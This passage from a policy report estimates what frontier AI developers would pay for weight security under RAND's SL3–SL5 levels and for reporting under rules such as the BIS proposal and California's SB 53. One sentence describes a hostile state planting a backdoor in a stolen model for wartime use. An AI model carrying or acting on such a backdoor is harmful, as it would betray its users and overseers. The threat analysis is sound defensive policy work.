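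Chips are harder to budget for because a developer can't yet buy everything the draft requires. The draft calls for AI chips that protect the weights even if an attacker controls the rest of the computer or has physical access. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some of these features but rely partly on the computer's main processor, and the usual commercial guarantees exclude physical attacks. A developer can press chipmakers for better hardware, which takes years to design, or limit existing chips to running small programs that it has checked for leaks. The second option avoids the wait but may take more engineering work.

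Some security hardware is cheap to buy but can disrupt a company's work. If a device let only one megabyte a second leave the area where the weights are stored, copying a two-terabyte model through it would take about 23 days, which would give the company time to notice. Ordinary text answers are small enough to pass through. But developers also train models across several data centers, which have to exchange large amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that such training might become infeasible under their limit, and suggest that companies might carry updates between sites once a day on encrypted drives. RAND's experts also disagreed sharply about output limits. Some thought companies could use them without hampering legitimate work, while others expected that they would severely harm it.

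Buildings are the largest one-off cost. Under the SL5 draft, a protected area needs continuous walls, floors and ceilings, entrances with interlocking doors, alarms, and shielding against signals leaking from electronics. IAPS says that installing security features from the start is simpler and more cost-effective than adding them later, so a rule announced two years ahead could cost much less than one that took effect immediately. Anthropic's compute spending has been growing fourfold a year, so most of the equipment it will use in two years is probably not installed yet.

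The cost of vetting depends on how many people need access to the weights. Some of RAND's experts wanted to reduce that number to the low tens, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. If each check took ten days of staff time at $2,264 a day, vetting 30 people would cost about $680,000 and vetting 500 would cost $11.3 million. The draft has five levels of vetting, from basic checks to interviews with the employee and references. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that a private company can vet people well enough to stop a determined state, and they leave open whether the government would have to help.

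**Slower research** could cost more than the vetting. The draft bans interactive coding in areas with direct access to weights, where staff would have to test and sign all code before running it. Researchers could still experiment in restricted environments elsewhere on the isolated network. If 500 researchers each lost half an hour of an eight-hour day, the lost time would cost $15.6 million a year in pay and overheads, excluding any delay to products.

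Stopping an attack can also leave chips idle, as the Foundation for American Innovation points out in its analysis of detection and response. Anthropic spends almost $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure, or about $110 million a day. If an investigation shut down a tenth of that capacity for one day, the company would have paid about $11 million for computing it couldn't use.

Protecting a company's research methods as well as its model weights would add costs. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) applies a similar five-level scale to the techniques that improve AI models. A person can pass on some of these techniques in a short conversation, so limits on outgoing data don't stop them from leaking. The report's security measures extend to remote work, travel and communication, and some would need government support or years of preparation. A rule that covers only weights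 would not require these measures, though a company worried about espionage might want them too.

### Testing the defenses

Outside security reviewers try to break into a company's systems, while the auditors in the previous section check its safety practices or test its models. RAND includes outside reviews from SL2 upward. At SL3, it recommends an elite outside team with substantial funding and access to the system's design and code. The team should also test what an insider could do. At SL4, the testers need experience with intelligence agencies, and the company repeatedly tries to extract its own weights.

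Suppose six outside specialists spend eight weeks on each exercise. At $3,000 a day per specialist, the fee is $720,000. If the developer contributes one staff day for every two outside days, its staff time adds $272,000. Four exercises a year would cost about $4 million, excluding repairs to any problems found.

*A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (Nevo) proposes quarterly exercises led by the National Security Agency (NSA), U.S. Cyber Command and the CIA. Commercial testers can't imitate some of the methods these agencies use. The NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already test defense contractors for free, according to *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025). If they also tested AI developers for free, a company would save the $2.9 million in yearly fees but still spend $1.1 million on staff time. It would also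 have to fix the weaknesses the agencies found, and they would probably find more than commercial testers would.

### Estimates for SL3, SL4 and SL5

There seems to be no published dollar or percentage estimate for SL3 or SL4. RAND's study says only that cost and effort rise significantly from level to level. The prices of staff, reviews and computing can still give a rough cost range.

If SL3 requires a security team of 50 to 150 people, at the same average cost as the safety specialists, the team and the quarterly outside exercises would cost $29 million to $79 million a year. For SL4, secure hardware, building work and lost performance might together add 1 to 5 percent to the cost of computing. This range is hypothetical, since none of the security studies gives a percentage.

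| Level | Company with $3.3 billion in yearly AI spending, half of it on computing | Company with $40 billion in yearly compute spending |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | $29 million–$79 million | $29 million–$79 million |
| SL4 | $46 million–$162 million | $429 million–$2.1 billion |

The table leaves out software licenses and the cost of slower research. The larger company would probably also need the larger team, if only because it has more data centers, but its SL4 cost depends almost entirely on the percentage applied to its computing spending. One percent of $40 billion is $400 million, about 16 times the cost of a 50-person team. A small change in the assumed performance of secure chips would therefore change that company's costs by more than the entire cost of SL3.

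The only cost figure for SL5 comes from Nevo, who writes that building full-scale facilities would take "tens of billions in funding". Most of that could go to chips, power and buildings that any large data center needs, but Nevo doesn't say how much is for security. If the facilities cost $20 billion and security made up 10 to 30 percent of that, security would cost $2 billion to $6 billion, or $400 million to $1.2 billion a year over five years, not counting guards and other running costs.

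For a company that can't use its existing data centers, the total cost of a new facility matters more than the share spent on security. A developer that spends $3.3 billion a year on AI would need six years of its entire AI budget to pay for a $20 billion facility. It would have to rent protected capacity or keep its models below whatever capability level triggered the SL5 requirement.

### Comparisons with defense and cloud rules

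The U.S. Defense Department has an official estimate for a related program, Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC), which requires contractors to show that they protect sensitive but unclassified information. RAND includes the highest of CMMC's three certification levels in SL3. According to the SBA Office of Advocacy's *DOD Issues Final CMMC Rule* (2024), Level 3 contractors must meet the requirements of Levels 1 and 2 and adopt 24 more security measures.

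The department estimated the total cost of CMMC at $4.0 billion a year using a 7 percent discount rate and $4.2 billion using 3 percent, according to GAO, which audits the government for Congress. The lower rate gives more weight to later years, so the higher result suggests that costs rise as the program expands. Dividing either total by the number of contractors would not give a usable estimate for an AI developer, because only a select group of contractors needs Level 3.

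The estimate also leaves out much of the security work. DefenseScoop reports that the department considered one-off and recurring engineering, assessment and yearly affirmations of compliance. But for Levels 1 and 2 it counted only assessment, certification and affirmation. According to SC Media's *New CMMC adoption cost projections released*, it reasoned that contractors had already paid to adopt the required protections. Only the Level 3 estimate includes the cost of the security measures.

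The estimate leaves out the cost of protections that earlier defense rules already required. This is a defensible way to calculate incremental cost, but it can understate what contractors had to spend. According to Mitch and colleagues, auditors found in 2019 that contractors in a sample had not consistently adopted the required controls, and some lacked multifactor authentication. Those contractors still had to pay for controls that the estimate treats as already in place. A cost study of frontier AI rules could similarly understate spending if it assumed that every developer had met its published security commitments.

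CMMC is also narrower in scope than SL3. It covers government information on contractors' systems, whereas a frontier developer has to protect a much larger file while thousands of chips use it and, often, while customers send requests to the model.

The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) sets security requirements for cloud services that federal agencies use. It has low, moderate and high tiers, and providers pay for outside assessments and continuous monitoring. RAND includes the high tier's standards in SL4. A comparable official cost figure for FedRAMP is hard to find, so the program is a better guide to what a developer would pay for than to how much it would cost.

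It also shows how a company can meet a security rule without protecting its most valuable systems. Federal agencies can use several frontier models through approved cloud services. Mitch and colleagues point out that this lets a developer serve the government without applying the full set of controls to the systems where it builds its models. The cloud service may be well protected while another copy of the weights sits on a research network. A developer with this approval has done only part of the work SL4 requires.

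### Four ways to organize the rules

Mitch and colleagues compare three compliance models for AI security with a fourth option based on voluntary cooperation. They describe the burden in words, with no dollar estimates, but their designs show what a developer would have to buy or do:

| Approach | What the developer would pay for | Who could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Required controls, a security plan, vulnerability scans, quarterly and incident reports, audits, support for government testers | No developer of a high-risk model |
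| Authorization for federal use | Controls that match the sensitivity of government data, a security plan, an accredited outside assessor, monitoring and renewal | Companies that don't sell to the government |
| Industry certification | Controls agreed by the industry, model registration, a self-assessment, an outside audit, monitoring | Companies that don't join |
| Self-regulation with government help | Measures the company chooses | Anyone |

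Government enforcement would probably cost the most because it covers every high-risk developer and sets the highest standards. In Mitch and colleagues' example, the strictest tier begins above 10^26 training operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold. The basic required controls would roughly match SL3, and the more flexible standards would aim for SL3 to SL4. A developer could choose how to meet the flexible standards but would have to write a plan and persuade the regulator that its methods were good enough. Smaller companies often lack the staff for this.

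The same proposal has a middle tier that starts at 10^23 operations, a thousandth of the FRONTIER Act's threshold. Companies in that tier would still need a security plan and yearly audits. The industry-wide cost could therefore grow mainly because the rule covered more companies, even if frontier developers paid no more.

Under federal authorization, the cost of security depends on what the government customer uses the model for. Developers whose models handle personnel data would need the equivalent of SL1 to SL3, while models for intelligence analysis or military decisions could need SL5. A company could decide that a government contract wasn't worth the expense, which limits both the burden on developers and the level of security the program can require.

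Industry certification could be cheaper because developers know which measures give the most protection for the money, but they would also have a commercial interest in keeping the standards low. Mitch and colleagues rate the burden as light in their summary but moderate in a later comparison. The moderate rating fits the design better, since members would still pay for outside audits and have to correct any failures.

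Independent checks would raise costs under all three compliance models, but dropping them would weaken the rules. Mitch and colleagues found that companies in both defense and health care often failed to meet security requirements when they could certify themselves.

### Would companies pay for this anyway?

Developers have strong commercial reasons to protect weights that cost hundreds of millions of dollars or more to produce. A competitor with a stolen copy could offer the same abilities without paying for the research. If Thiergart's estimate is right, most frontier developers had done much of the SL3 work by mid-2025, before any frontier law applied in the United States.

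If a developer already did 80 percent of the work, a rule requiring SL3 would add $6 million to $16 million a year, rather than the full estimated $29 million to $79 million. Five such developers would together pay $29 million to $79 million, well below CBO's $214 million threshold, compared with $144 million to $394 million if all five started from nothing.

Companies have weaker commercial incentives to secure model weights at SL4 and SL5. A company considers its own losses from a theft, but a hostile state could use the stolen model for cyberattacks or weapons research and harm people with no connection to the company. Nevo gives the example of a foreign government that hides a backdoor in a model for use in wartime, which would not affect the company's profits in peacetime.

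Suppose a security measure costs $100 million a year and reduces the yearly chance of theft by one percentage point. A theft would cost the company $5 billion and everyone else $50 billion. The measure would save the company an expected $50 million a year, so the company would lose money by adopting it. The expected saving for the company and the public together would be $550 million a year, so a rule requiring the measure would be worthwhile, and almost all of the measure's cost would be incremental. If the measure cost $30 million a year, the company would buy it anyway and the rule would not add to its spending.

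The $50 billion figure is the weak point in this argument. Mitch and colleagues note that, unlike nuclear power, the AI industry has little precedent for a security failure causing serious harm to society. If policymakers think the danger is small, they have less reason to make companies buy more protection than the companies want. But the absence of a past disaster is weak evidence about the danger from models much more capable than earlier ones.

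Competition can reduce spending further. A developer that isolates its research network may fall behind rivals that don't, even if all of them would prefer better security. A common rule would remove some of this disadvantage among the companies it covered, but not against foreign competitors. Nevo also points to weak voluntary promises. One version of Google DeepMind's safety framework planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and OpenAI's framework committed to no concrete security measures for a comparable danger. Companies may do more than they promise, and Thiergart thought most were already moving beyond SL2. Still, these promises give little reason to assume that developers would pay for SL4 or SL5 without a rule.

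A government could also pay for part of the protection. Nevo proposes that the Defense or Energy Department lead the construction of SL5 data centers, which the government would own and run with private partners. Developers would avoid much of the construction cost but would still pay for vetting their staff, adapting their software and working under the facility's restrictions.

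## Official hour counts for documentation and reporting

Most reporting is desk work, so government agencies estimate its cost in burden hours, the staff time needed to supply the information. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires U.S. federal agencies to publish such an estimate when they want to collect information from the public. In 2024 the Commerce Department estimated that quarterly reports on frontier AI would take the covered companies a combined 5,000 hours a year. Even at $283 an hour, the earlier estimate of a safety specialist's cost including overheads, this comes to only $1.4 million, about a third of what one developer might spend on quarterly security exercises.

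### Writing a report and producing its facts

Frontier rules call for safety frameworks, transparency reports, risk summaries, incident reports, registrations and replies to regulators. A transparency report might include one sentence on a model's performance in a biological weapons test that may have taken months of specialists' time and a lot of computing. Those expenses count as staff and evaluation costs. The cost of writing covers collecting and checking the results, drafting the text, removing trade secrets and getting approval. Legal review is worth paying for because a statement that violates SB 53 can bring a penalty of up to $1 million, according to the California Senate Rules Committee's analysis of the final bill, *SB 53* (2025).

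The amount of writing also depends on how much a developer has to report. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee noted that SB 53 sets no particular standards for these disclosures. Developers only have to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. A company that does little testing can therefore write a short report, and a low hour count may mean it had little to describe.

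### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its proposal in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11. The rule would have covered companies that trained a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to do so within six months. It would also have covered owners of very large computing clusters, whether or not they trained models.

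Every quarter, a covered company would email BIS a notice of its plans for the next six months. BIS would then send questions about the company's training activities, the ownership and protection of its model weights, its red-teaming results, and other safety matters. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to correct an incomplete answer, and seven days to reply to requests for clarification. After its last covered activity, it would have to confirm for seven quarters that it had nothing to report.

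BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents combined and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. The proposal doesn't show how BIS calculated the total, and it gives no per-company figure or dollar cost. If 15 companies split the hours equally, each would spend about 333 hours a year, or about 83 a quarter. If there were only five companies, each would spend 1,000 hours a year.

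The table converts hours to dollars using wages from an official assessment of California privacy rules, which Rinehart reports. The assessment's blended wage of $56.40 an hour is the average for office support staff, compliance officers and lawyers. That average excludes engineers, but BIS's questions are largely technical, so the last column uses the $283 rate for a safety specialist.

| Companies sharing 5,000 hours | Hours each | At the blended wage of $56.40 | At a lawyer's wage of $100.61 | At $283 for a specialist |
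|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 333 | $18,800 | $33,500 | $94,300 |
| 10 | 500 | $28,200 | $50,300 | $141,500 |
| 5 | 1,000 | $56,400 | $100,600 | $283,000 |

The lower rows assume that the total stays at 5,000 hours. But agencies usually multiply the number of respondents by the number of reports and the hours per report to get the total. If BIS calculated the 5,000 hours this way for 15 companies, five companies would still need 333 hours each, and the total would fall to 1,667.

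Developers may also need more hours than cluster owners, which the average doesn't show. A company that only owns a cluster mainly has to report the cluster's existence, location and computing power. Suppose ten of the 15 companies were cluster owners that needed 100 hours each. The five developers would then account for the other 4,000 hours, or 800 each, more than twice the average.

In January 2024, BIS sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing such models or planning to. Under the proposed rule, companies that had completed the survey would report only what had changed since. BIS could have asked them how long the survey took and based its estimate on their answers, but the proposal gives no such figure.

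The proposal depended on President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI. The Institute for Law & AI expected the reporting requirements to last unless the next administration scrapped them. *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, from the law firm Jenner & Block, notes that the order is no longer in force. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists the rule as proposed, not final, in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), so there are no filings under the rule to compare with the 5,000 hours.

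### Industry's objection

Three trade groups told BIS in October 2024 that its estimate, an average of 333 hours, was too low, but none offered another number. CCIA wrote in *Comments of the Computer & Communications Industry Association* (2024) that the figure "vastly underestimates the time and resource intensity involved". The Software & Information Industry Association (SIIA) made the same complaint in *Establishing Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced AI Models* (2024), citing its members' experience.

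The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024) surveyed its members and gave the most specific explanation. It said each report would need input from staff who manage computing infrastructure, staff who build models, evaluators and red-teamers, business teams that forecast customers' computing needs, and the lawyers who support them all. If two people from each of these five groups worked on a report, 83 hours a quarter would give each person about one working day. That is very little time to answer technical questions, check the answers and respond to follow-ups, so the objection is plausible.

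The Chamber also wrongly called 333 hours the maximum per company. It is the average for 15 companies, and it would be higher if fewer companies shared the same total.

All three groups had an interest in a high estimate, because they were asking for less frequent reports. The Chamber wanted annual reports, while the other two would also have accepted reports every six months. Annual reporting would cut the average from 333 hours to 83 only if a yearly report took no longer than a quarterly one. It would probably take longer, because it would have to cover a year of changes.

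Some of the expected burden came from unclear wording, so a clearer rule could have saved hours without removing any of the questions. All three groups asked whether a company would have to keep reporting on a cluster it had already described. BIS promised in its explanation of the rule that a company with no changes could send a simple notice, but CCIA wanted this stated in the rule itself.

Rinehart found one dollar estimate in the press. Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, told the trade publication PYMNTS that the rule could cost a company $570,000 to $815,500 a year. At $283 an hour, this would pay for about 2,000 to 2,900 hours, or six to nine times the official average. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency payments, so Wan was not describing the work of a frontier developer.

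### Why simulated answers are weak evidence

Rinehart asked ChatGPT, Grok and Claude to act as compliance officers at a covered company and estimate the hours the BIS rule would require. Only Claude's estimate, 1,140 hours, was far above the official average.

The models' estimates also divided the work differently. Claude's had more detailed categories for staff training and technical evaluation, while ChatGPT's had fewer, broader ones. An estimate that counts the evaluation itself as reporting includes work that belongs under testing, so it can be higher even if the amount of writing is the same.

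Similar answers from several models would not be independent confirmation, since the models were trained on much of the same text. A slightly different prompt might also have produced different numbers.

Rinehart took the idea from a 2024 study that used interviews to simulate 1,052 real people and then measured how closely the simulations matched them. For the test of the BIS rule, Rinehart did not build the simulated compliance officers from interviews with real ones, and had no real officers' answers to compare with the simulated ones. A survey of a few companies that had answered BIS's January 2024 questions would have been better evidence.

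Reporting would not be a large expense for a frontier developer, even using the highest answer. Claude's answer of 1,140 hours would cost about $323,000 at $283 an hour.

### How agencies get their hours wrong

Official estimates can be wrong in either direction. *Paperwork Reduction Act* (2018), by the federal auditor GAO, examined the 50 largest requests to collect information at each of four agencies. One request underestimated the burden by as much as $270 million, and another overestimated it by more than 12 million hours. These were arithmetic errors and inconsistencies between documents, which both the agencies and the White House budget office (OMB) had missed. GAO did not measure how long people took to fill in the forms, so its findings do not show whether official estimates are usually too high or too low.

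When agencies had no data on how long a response took, they relied on professional judgment. The Food and Drug Administration, for example, first assumed that a pharmacist needed five seconds to give a patient a medication guide. After a distributor pointed out that some pharmacists had to print the guide first, the agency raised its estimate to three minutes, 36 times as long. If BIS's average were too low by the same factor, the correct figure would be 12,000 hours per company, or $3.4 million a year at $283 an hour.

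Such corrections are uncommon. Only six of the 200 requests showed that the agency had consulted people about burden hours beyond the required public notice. The Niskanen Center (2025), a think tank, considers the act's process for public input "rarely effective". Of the four agencies, only the Internal Revenue Service reported surveying the people who filled in its forms on how much time and money they spent. A regulator with five or ten frontier developers could easily do this by asking each to record its hours for the first few reports.

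GAO also found that 76 of the 200 requests, like the BIS proposal, gave no dollar cost for people's time. When an agency did estimate the cost of employees' time, it usually counted wages but not benefits. Adding 30 percent to the $56.40 wage for benefits and overheads would raise the cost of 333 hours from about $18,800 to $24,400.

OMB tells agencies to leave out work that companies do as a usual business practice, so burden hours should count only the extra time a rule requires. If a developer already writes up its red-team results for its own managers, only the extra work of preparing them for BIS should count. The BIS proposal does not explain whether the 5,000 hours exclude work that developers already do. The trade groups may have counted all the time their members would spend on the reports, which could account for part of the dispute with industry.

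California's privacy-rule assessment is easier to check because its economists showed their inputs. They used industry interviews to estimate that a required risk assessment would take 120 hours in the first year, which costs $6,768 at $56.40 an hour. For rules on automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of a software developer's time, at $91.14 an hour. They expected later years to cost 15 to 30 percent as much as the first, and they calculated the statewide cost with 25, 50 and 100 percent of businesses covered. Readers can change any of these assumptions and recalculate, which is impossible with BIS's single total. The hour estimates don't apply to frontier AI, because the privacy rules could cover as many as 52,326 businesses, most of them doing much simpler work.

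### The estimates for SB 53

The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) reports that the state Justice Department expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that. The money would pay for eight staff and outside consultants to review incident reports, investigate, publish reports and enforce the law. The analysis gives no hours or costs for developers.

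Even the state's figure doesn't match the final law well. The committee analyzed a July 2025 version of the bill, which required annual outside audits from 2030 and incident reports to the Justice Department. The legislature later removed the audits and redirected the incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. The California Senate Rules Committee still repeated the old Justice Department estimate in its September analysis of the amended bill.

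The bill's supporters, including the Secure AI Project, argued that its requirements were "minimal compared to what companies are already voluntarily doing". They gave no hours either, and they had as much interest in a low estimate as the trade groups had in a high one. Their claim is still plausible for the large developers that had published safety frameworks before the law, but a developer that had never published one would have to write it from scratch.

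### A hypothetical year of paperwork

The available hour counts can be combined into a rough yearly total for a very large developer under the FRONTIER Act. The 500 hours for a first framework are the middle of the range in the chatbot analysis of New York's RAISE bill. The 400 hours for a transparency report are the invented figure from the earlier cost example, and the 83 hours for a quarterly summary are BIS's average with 15 companies. The other rows are assumptions.

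| Document | Number a year | Hours each | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| First safety framework | 1 | 500 | 500 |
| Transparency report | 4 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Summary of risks from internal use | 4 | 83 | 332 |
| Critical safety incident report | 2 | 60 | 120 |
| Registration | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Replies to the IVO and the government | 2 | 200 | 400 |
| **Total** | | | **2,962** |

At $283 an hour, the total cost is about $840,000, and the work would occupy fewer than two full-time specialists. If the company already did 70 percent of this work, the added cost would be about $250,000.

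Transparency reports take more than half the hours, so the total depends heavily on how often the company releases models. Eight releases a year instead of four would raise the cost to about $1.3 million. A developer that released several versions of one model could save time by reusing parts of its earlier reports.

Different rules can also require the same facts in different forms. SIIA asked BIS to coordinate its questions with the EU's Code of Practice and other foreign requirements so that companies would not have to report twice. If a second government required its own version of every document, and each version took half as long to write as the original, the yearly total would rise by $420,000. If the second government accepted the original documents instead, both governments would get the same information without this added cost.

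A filing deadline can burden a company more than the hours a report takes. An incident report may take only 60 hours to write, but a company with 72 hours to file it needs several people to drop other work at once. BIS's seven-day limit for clarifications would have had a similar but smaller effect. Hour counts leave out the cost of keeping those people available, which should be counted under incident-response staff.

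### Work that AI can take over

Much of this writing could be automated. *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, from the Institute for Law & AI, lists tasks that AI agents could do, including filing reports, writing to regulators, following changes in the law, turning new requirements into company procedures, and designing and delivering staff training. Together, these tasks cover some part of almost every row in the table.

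AI can't shorten a fixed waiting period, such as a rule that a company must wait six months before distributing a model's weights. Some of the paperwork also depends on human judgment. An agent can search logs for signs of a security breach and draft the incident report, but a manager has to decide whether the evidence is strong enough to trigger the 72-hour reporting deadline. Someone also has to decide which details are trade secrets and whether the remaining risk is acceptable. An agent can prepare the arguments, but the company is responsible for the decision and pays the penalty if a published statement is false.

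The institute proposes that companies using approved compliance software could face fewer inspections or be presumed compliant. They would lose this protection if they gave the software incomplete or misleading information, so someone would still have to check which records it received. That checking would use up part of the time saved.

Its other main proposal is an "automatability trigger", which delays a rule until AI can do the compliance work cheaply. In the institute's example, a law on exporting the weights of dangerous biology models would take effect only after the Commerce Department found a tool that could identify the covered models. The tool would need false positive and false negative rates of no more than 1 percent each, and could cost no more than $10,000 per model.

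A trigger makes less sense for frontier reporting. If AI halved the hours in the table, a very large developer would save about $420,000 a year, less than the cost of one safety specialist. Regulators would go without the reports while they waited for that saving. The institute acknowledges that a trigger can make rules take effect too late if dangerous abilities arrive before the compliance tools.

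Regulators could also use AI, for example to answer companies' questions about a rule almost immediately. That would have helped with the confusion over clusters in the BIS proposal. But when reporting takes less time, an agency can more easily justify asking for more of it. If a quarterly report took ten hours instead of 83, an agency could ask for one every month and still claim a lower burden than before.
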